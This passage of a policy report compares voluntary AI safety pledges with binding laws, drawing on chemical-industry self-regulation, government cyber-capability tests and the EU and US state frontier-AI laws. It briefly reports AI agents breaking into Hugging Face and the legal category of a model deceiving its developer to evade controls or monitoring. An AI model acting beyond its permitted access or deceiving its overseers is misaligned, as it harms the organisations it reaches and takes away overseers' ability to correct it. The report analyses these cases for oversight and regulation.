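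That may be true, or the companies may have kept quiet. Chinese rules require them to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville points out that no comprehensive American federal law requires public disclosure either, so OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a good deal that they could have withheld. Ranking companies by known incidents would penalise the ones that disclose them.

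The leading labs' commitments seem to go together with better protection against people who misuse a model, which the government tests measured. There seems to be little sign so far of better protection against a model that acts on its own. The companies with the most detailed commitments have the worst public record on that risk, though they are probably also the most honest in reporting it.

### Whether developers behind the frontier can promise less

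Smaller developers have a reasonable argument for lighter commitments. Releasing a model that can do only what other models could already do adds little danger, because the leading labs will have met any new risk first and defenders will have had time to prepare. Testing for severe risks also requires specialists, whom a company with 200 staff may be unable to hire. On this view, holding Naver to the same commitments as OpenAI would protect nobody and leave the market to the richest firms.

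How much time defenders get depends on how far behind these developers are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this for cyberattacks. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that take an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

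Estimates of how far models trail the leaders vary with the model and the subject. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models across five fields, including mathematics and software. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was only five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, but it did much worse in the simulated network attack. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it uses fewer scenarios.

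A lag of four to eight months does little to justify lighter commitments from developers behind the leading labs. Suppose a leading lab finds in February that its new model can carry out a dangerous kind of attack, and adds filters, monitoring and a way to ban abusive users. By October at the latest, anyone can get an open-weight model with the same ability and none of those protections. The lab's safeguards have protected the public for only a few months, and a hospital with old software may not have updated it in that time.

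The lag might not stay this short. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has ever recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November. Kimi K3 had not done so in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached between steps 28 and 29. On a test of 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for about 20. But it did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this was much easier than breaking into a well-run bank, but the assessment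 concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small and poorly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it access.

Criminals may also prefer a weaker model if it is cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who doesn't mind failing often could run the DeepSeek model about seventy times for the price of one Claude run.

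The low prices also weaken the argument that small developers can't afford safety testing. Ten runs of that exercise with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. Experts had to build the simulated network, but some cyber tests are public, and governments have been willing to run others themselves. Biological risks are harder to test, since a proper study may need a laboratory and months of work. A small developer could fairly say that it can't afford such a study, but the claim would be less convincing for tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

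The argument for lighter commitments is stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a closed model a year behind the frontier turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter, ban the people misusing it or withdraw it. None of that works once the weights are public, so a developer that skips testing before releasing them can't make up for it afterwards.

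Open weights also have benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change, and safety researchers can study its internal workings. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

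A developer that wants to keep publishing weights could still commit to test each model before publishing the weights, warn the owners of vulnerable software first, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, and keep material on attacking computers out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, considers that last measure a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though not a complete solution. Such a commitment would require a lot of work before release from a company four months behind the frontier, but almost none from a company that trains a modest translation model.

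## What theory and other industries say about voluntary pledges

A promise to test models before publishing their weights would greatly burden some developers and barely affect others. Differences like this partly explain why some companies sign pledges and others don't. The best evidence on whether signing changes what a company does comes from older industries, especially chemicals, where researchers have compared members of voluntary programmes with similar companies that didn't join.

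### Why some companies sign

In the usual economic account, a company joins a voluntary programme when it expects to gain more than it spends. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, use this assumption to model membership of a chemical industry programme. The gains come mainly from a better reputation and from heading off stricter rules. In symbols, a company signs when

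C < R + p × L

Here C is the cost of keeping the pledge, R is the value of the better reputation, L is what regulation would cost the company, and p is the probability that signing prevents that regulation.

Suppose keeping the pledge costs a company 10 and regulation would cost it 30. If signing has a 0.2 probability of preventing regulation, it saves the company 6 on average. A well-known company that also gains 8 in reputation will sign, but an obscure one that gains only 1 won't. If the probability rises to 0.5, the average saving rises to 15 and both companies sign.

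| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known company (R = 8) | 8 + 6 = 14, more than 10: signs | 8 + 15 = 23: signs |
| Obscure company (R = 1) | 1 + 6 = 7, less than 10: stays out | 1 + 15 = 16: signs |

Signing is worthwhile for the obscure company only if the probability is above 0.3, while the threshold for the well-known one is only about 0.07. So if governments want small developers to sign, a believable threat of regulation probably matters more than the publicity of appearing with a minister.

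The formula's other terms also vary between companies. The White House commitments of 2023 required relatively little extra work from OpenAI if it was already testing its models in the ways they describe. If Naver sells little in the United States, American regulation would affect it little, so the company has less reason to help avert such regulation. The EU's code for general-purpose models fits the formula less well, because the AI Act is already law and signing the code only makes compliance easier to prove.

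Some executives presumably sign voluntary pledges because they think it is right. Others may copy their competitors, a possibility King and Lenox allow for in their study of the chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

### Free riding

For most companies, the probability p is smaller than it looks, because it includes only how much a company's own signature changes the chance of regulation. Suppose there are ten obscure companies with the costs above, and each signature lowers the chance of regulation by 5 percentage points. If all ten sign, each comes out 6 ahead, because it saves 15, gains 1 in reputation and spends 10. But a company that stays out while the other nine sign saves 13.5 and spends nothing, and a company that signs alone spends 10 to gain 2.5. Each company does better by staying out whatever the others do, so nobody signs, and each misses the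 6 it would have gained if all had signed.

A very large company may sign a pledge even if others free-ride on its efforts. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gained by joining anyway. Governments would probably also see little point in an AI pledge that OpenAI and Google refused to sign, so those companies' signatures matter far more than a small developer's. Theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise, similarly finds that enough companies cut pollution to keep a programme credible while the rest free-ride.

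Jennifer Nash, who studied the codes of American trade associations, points out that companies can benefit from much of what an association does, such as lobbying, without joining. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts, which arguably include frontier AI.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety in frontier AI as "a classic free-rider problem" if companies are purely self-interested. To cooperate on safety, competitors also have to trust one another, stay within competition law and overcome their different views of the risks. The article proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer setting safety rules for every company it covers. All developers would then have to take part, and they might even profit, since an accident like Three Mile Island at one company could turn the public against all of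 them.

Some companies may want regulation for the same reason. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it. In some cases a safety rule leaves both companies better off and the product safer, because each can rely on the other to do its share. In other cases a weak rule leads the first company to cut its spending on safety, and the product meets the legal minimum but is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

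A company that wants its rivals regulated has no reason to sign a pledge to avert regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow development until safeguards caught up, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. He signed the White House accord that month, so he must have had a reason other than averting regulation.

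### Signing without keeping the promise

The formula assumes that a company that signs will keep its pledge. If it can break the pledge unnoticed, signing has almost no downside, and even the obscure company gains from it.

Suppose a company would spend 10 to keep a pledge and lose 40 if it were caught breaking it. If outsiders catch one broken pledge in ten, the expected loss from breaking it is 4, which is less than the cost of keeping it. If auditors catch half of all broken pledges, the expected loss rises to 20 and keeping the pledge is cheaper. Raising the chance of detection can therefore deter a company as much as raising the penalty.

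In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard as the main obstacles to self-regulation. Adverse selection means poor performers join to look like everyone else. Moral hazard means members do less than they promised because nobody can see what they are doing. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, seems to have had both problems.

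### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between companies, so careless firms hurt the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

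The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox note that using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

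King and Lenox measured the effect with the emissions reports that American factories must file. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, which fits the economic account. The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join. They may have wanted protection from criticism, or had the most to learn from other members.

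Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies. However, that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it had little power to detect a difference. The study found no evidence that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

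A company might also join because its plants are unusually hard to clean up, in which case slow progress would be weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, if local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner.

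The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants produced 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year on average, so membership set plants back nearly four years. The working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, also found no reduction, but found an increase in only some tests. The failure to cut pollution is therefore better established than the size of the increase.

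King and Lenox suggest that a pollution programme can raise pollution when membership works as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. Pressure on the worst ones can then ease, so they make less effort. The same could happen with AI pledges if customers or politicians treat a signature as evidence of safety.

Responsible Care may have done better on accidents, as there is some evidence that its members had fewer of them. That would make sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm other people. An AI company likewise has its own reasons to prevent theft of its model, but less reason to spend money protecting strangers from the model's users.

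These results describe the programme's early years. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a report in Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### ISO 14001

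The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in 1996. To gain certification, a facility reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, assigns responsibilities, and prepares to correct any problems. Companies may declare themselves compliant, but the organization strongly encourages outside audits, and certified facilities must renew every year. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, so a company has to do more than sign a pledge to join.

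In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of clean air rules. After adjusting for each facility's earlier record and for the kinds of facility that tend to seek certification, they estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

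The result is encouraging but not very secure. Potoski and Prakash also report averages of 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for others, a gap of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore seems to come from the statistical correction for which facilities chose to join. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities might have joined, and they don't claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law behind it were weaker.

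The comparison with Responsible Care is also inexact, because obeying the law is a different outcome from polluting less. However, Prakash and Potoski later concluded in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members on average do both.

### What separated the programmes that worked

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

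| Programme | Who checked | What happened to members that fell short | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | The company itself | Expulsion was possible, but the association hadn't used it | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase |
| ISO 14001 | Mostly outside auditors | No formal penalties, but certification needed yearly renewal | About 25 fewer days a year in breach of clean air rules |
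| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute, with the regulator behind it | The regulator could shut a plant | Much lower risk of accidents, in the view of the scholar Joseph Rees |

The clearest difference is outside checking. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers and regulators, who repeatedly said that external audits helped prevent deliberate shirking. ISO 14001 discouraged shirking without heavy penalties, which suggests that detection can be enough when customers and regulators care about the certificate. Detection may not be enough for AI, because few customers could tell a good safety audit from a poor one.

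The nuclear institute had other advantages. It dealt with few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups to discipline members. They also need clear, impartial checks, often by third parties, and a place to negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

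The Seoul commitments have little of this. The White House accord has more, since each company is supposed to have an outside auditor and the signatories promise to meet regularly about standards. But it has no penalties and, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, doesn't require companies to publish their audits. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required every sizeable chemical plant to report its emissions. There is no comparable public record of how often an AI company's safeguards fail.

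### Defenders and critics of the 2026 accord

Defenders of AI pledges say that companies can make them quickly and adapt them as the technology changes, and that the pledges serve as a draft for later law. Wang and colleagues criticize how companies kept the 2023 commitments, but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and work to the same standard in several countries.

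The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, makes much of this case for the accord. It likes that companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any. It also calls the accord a "valuable building block" for regulation and compares it to proposals in Congress.

Speed is the easiest of these claims to accept, since a law would almost certainly have taken longer than a one-page pledge. Flexibility is more doubtful, because companies can adapt a standard like this to whatever they were already doing as well as to new risks. The chemical association also let its members "move at the pace that's right for them", and many moved slowly. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall,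 a law professor in Sydney whom Nautilus quotes, found it "deeply unimpressive" for much the same reason.

The Cato Institute argues that the pledge has some force because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company that broke a public promise. A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies is less hopeful, noting in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly. If that reading is right, the commission would struggle to show that a company had broken the accord, though the dates the companies agreed in December may give it firmer grounds.

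The accord is a mixed success as a draft for law. The former official considers it less detailed than the 2023 commitments, which is disappointing after three years. But the outside auditor and the board committee are new, and a legislator could copy both.

Critics suspect that companies make pledges to avoid regulation. The psychologist Gary Marcus summarised the accord's real meaning as "We agree not to be regulated", followed by "Trust us". The suspicion is reasonable because averting regulation is a standard reason for signing, although the accord's text says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Nobody can easily show that the accord has delayed a law, because that depends on what the government would have done without it. If the Trump administration was never going to regulate, the accord didn't replace any law, but the companies also have less to fear if they ignore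 it.

The complaint that pledges reward companies for signing rather than acting has better support. Wang and colleagues warn that a company's promise can give the illusion of significant action, and the early record of Responsible Care suggests that this happens. The former official says the accord does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing the limits of their models.

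Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety advocate, responded to the accord by saying self-regulation "isn't working". He wrote this after a summer of incidents, but they happened before the accord, so they can't show that it failed. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its newest model over safety concerns, which suggests that a company can restrain itself without a law, at least after a scandal.

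The companies that didn't sign may be a bigger problem. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer ignored the accord. Courts might eventually treat it as the industry's standard of care and hold everyone to it, but that would take time, and smaller developers had no say in the text. The institute also worries that the accord doesn't limit how the government may punish companies, which could lead to arbitrary sanctions.

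*Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, describes the classic answer to free riders as mutual coercion, in which most companies comply voluntarily on condition that somebody forces the unwilling minority to comply too. The six signatories of the accord can't force Microsoft or Amazon to comply, let alone DeepSeek.

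## How pledges compare with binding rules

Governments can impose rules on companies that won't make voluntary pledges, and several have begun to. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. These laws mostly require what the leading labs had already promised and add penalties for noncompliance. They leave out many of the companies that have promised least, because the duties on severe risks generally apply only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power.

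### Pledges and laws side by side

The table compares two of the pledges with the four laws. Lawmakers measure training compute in operations, or single calculations, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| | Who is covered | What they must publish | Incident reporting | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (pledge) | 20 signatories, for frontier models | Safety framework; progress on the commitments | No deadline | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | None |
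| White House accord, 2026 (pledge) | 6 signatories | Nothing | No deadline | External auditor | None |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training content | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework; report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
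| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state laws add the most on incidents and penalties, but the Seoul commitments are stricter about holding back a dangerous model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which requires a large developer to describe its capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews them before deciding to release a model. The text doesn't set a level of risk at which the company must stop. Its clause on outside testers is no stricter than the Seoul one, since a company only has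 to describe its approach to using them.

California's law mainly makes a company's own framework binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the document, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Microsoft, for example, has said it will pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. If it includes that promise in the framework it publishes under the law, and releases the model anyway, the state's attorney general can sue. Before 2026, breaking the promise would mainly have embarrassed the company.

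A company can still change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must justify the change and publish the new version within 30 days. Anthropic could have legally dropped its pledge to pause by following these steps. The rule may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that fears a fine has a reason to keep the legally required document modest and put bolder promises elsewhere. Anthropic and possibly OpenAI already keep separate documents for their voluntary and legal commitments. They may have other reasons for doing so, but which document a promise is in makes a practical difference.

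### A law behind a voluntary code

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, which include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation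 and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 therefore also addresses some of the same issues as ethical commitments.

These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for breaching them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

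Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models therefore did not change its duties. If it offers a model above the 10²⁵ threshold in Europe, it has to assess and reduce the model's severe risks, as any other developer would. It lost only a ready-made way to prove that it has done so. The European Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, so OpenAI can point to the chapter it followed, while Meta has to design its own proof and persuade the AI Office that it is sufficient.

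Zhipu promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, didn't publish one by the deadline, and faced no penalty. A company that ignored Article 55 could face a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover, whether or not it had signed anything.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30% of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for missing paperwork, but the Act could be much harsher on a small developer than any pledge.

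### The three state laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

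The definition closes a loophole in frameworks like Amazon's, which let a developer cite another company's open-weight model as a reason not to worry about its own. In California and New York, a developer can discount information that people can find elsewhere only if the other source isn't a foundation model (roughly what this comparison calls a general-purpose model), so two developers can't each excuse their own model by citing the other's.

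#### What counts as an incident

The bar for reporting is high. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

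OpenAI disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, even though California's law may not have required it to report the incident, one of the most serious known AI incidents of the year. There is no sign that anyone was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The law's provision on deception might apply, but OpenAI could dispute almost every term in it.

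The public won't see any reports companies do file. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records law and will publish only yearly summaries without company names. The summaries will be little help to an outsider comparing xAI's record with Anthropic's, though the authorities will know more than they did before.

#### Audits and whistleblowers

The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tries to fix this by requiring a yearly audit, starting in 2028, by an independent body with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied, describe each failure and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit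 report and send it to state officials.

This improves on the White House accord, under which the results go to a committee of the company's own board. The auditor checks the company largely against rules the company wrote, as under the accord. But the framework and the audit would both be public, so outside experts could at least point out a lax threshold.

The laws also protect some staff who report problems. In California a developer can't punish an employee for telling the authorities that the company has broken the law or poses a catastrophic danger, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects others. The protections could matter a lot, because an engineer who knows that the company skipped a test is probably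 the person most likely to expose it.

#### How lawmakers softened the laws

The California and New York legislatures cited the uneven results of voluntary commitments as a reason for acting. In nearly identical findings, they credited major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that "not all developers" gave the public consistent and sufficient information.

Laws, like pledges, can be weakened by negotiation, and both of these became milder before they took their present form. An earlier version of California's bill required outside audits from 2030, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show, but the enacted text doesn't. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties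 by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The penalties that remain are small for the companies they apply to. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If delaying a launch to finish its tests cost it a week's sales, it would lose almost $400 million, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. A state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and questions from investors, which may worry the company more than the fine.

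### Which companies the thresholds catch

Whether a law covers a company depends mainly on training compute. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each word or piece of a word (a token), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The factor of six is roughly the number of calculations that training requires for each parameter and token.

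DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, the basis of the R1 model that the American government tested, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably larger. The laws also count later stages of training, which these estimates leave out.

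| Company | EU: basic duties | EU: severe-risk duties | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Smaller model developer | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Only above 10²⁵ operations | Only above 10²⁶; most duties need $500 million in revenue too |
| Chinese open-weight developer | Yes, but fewer | Only above 10²⁵ operations | As above, and hard to enforce |
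| Application company | No, unless it heavily retrains a model | No, with the same exception | No |

#### A leading lab

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't usually publish their training compute, but they almost certainly used more than 10²⁶ operations to train their strongest models, and their revenue is far above $500 million. They have to obey all four laws as each takes effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI would have the same duties for any model they train on that scale, whether or not they signed the accord.

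#### A smaller model developer

Mistral and Cohere offer models in the EU, so they have the basic duties whatever the size of their models. They also have the duties on severe risks if one of their models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The state laws apply only if a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, however much the company earns.

If a company like Cohere trained such a model while its revenue was still $300 million, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a "large" one. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It wouldn't need a safety framework. The fines in California's law apply only to large frontier developers, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same limit in its main penalty clause,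 so those clauses wouldn't let either state fine this company for ignoring its duties.

The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so Naver, Samsung and Alibaba can't avoid it by putting their AI work in a small subsidiary. Whether they are covered depends only on the compute threshold.

#### A Chinese open-weight developer

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. Developers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would have only these lighter duties, and the AI Office would have no general right to demand an assessment of weapons risks unless the Commission designated the model as carrying systemic risk.

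New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so a very large Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan could fall under it. But the state would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou with no American assets. The Commission's power to recall a model would also be less effective for open-weight models than for closed ones, since it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

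The bigger gap is that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. British government testers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. If training it took less than 10²⁶ operations, which is quite possible, no American frontier law covers it, though the closed models it matched may well be covered.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can work out in advance whether it will cross it, whereas a threshold based on ability would require the company to test the model before anyone knew which tests the law required. More companies will also cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. California's legislature noted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in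 Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review of the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would need another law.

#### An application company

A company that sells a homework tutor built on another company's model is outside all of these frontier rules. Adapting the model doesn't usually change this. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines the term similarly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Very few application companies would use that much compute.

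Developers beyond the leading labs have other legal duties, some of which are closer to ethical commitments. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to disclose that they are automated and deepfakes to carry labels. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and deciding on loans, until December 2027, and some until August 2028. Until those rules take effect, an employer's promise to check its hiring software for bias goes further than the AI Act requires, although discrimination law still applies.

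### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and take extra precautions in areas such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and manage safety risks. The law therefore binds Kakao and LG AI Research, neither of which signed the Seoul safety commitments. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

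China mainly regulates the services that companies offer to the public. Under interim measures from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also cover banned content, discrimination and personal data, among other things. They don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they barely affect what happens when somebody in Europe downloads the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba face stricter binding rules on what a chatbot may say than many American companies do, but the measures contain nothing like Article 55's duties on weapons or loss of control.

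### Attempts to override the state laws

The American state laws would lose much of their force if Congress or the courts overrode them, which hasn't happened so far. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Federal attempts to block state AI laws began in 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict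 with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

The pressure may work even without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices, which EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. xAI had already signed the Seoul commitments, and it signed the White House accord four months after Colorado replaced the law. A company's signature on a pledge evidently doesn't mean that it accepts binding law, though accepting one set of rules and contesting another isn't inconsistent.

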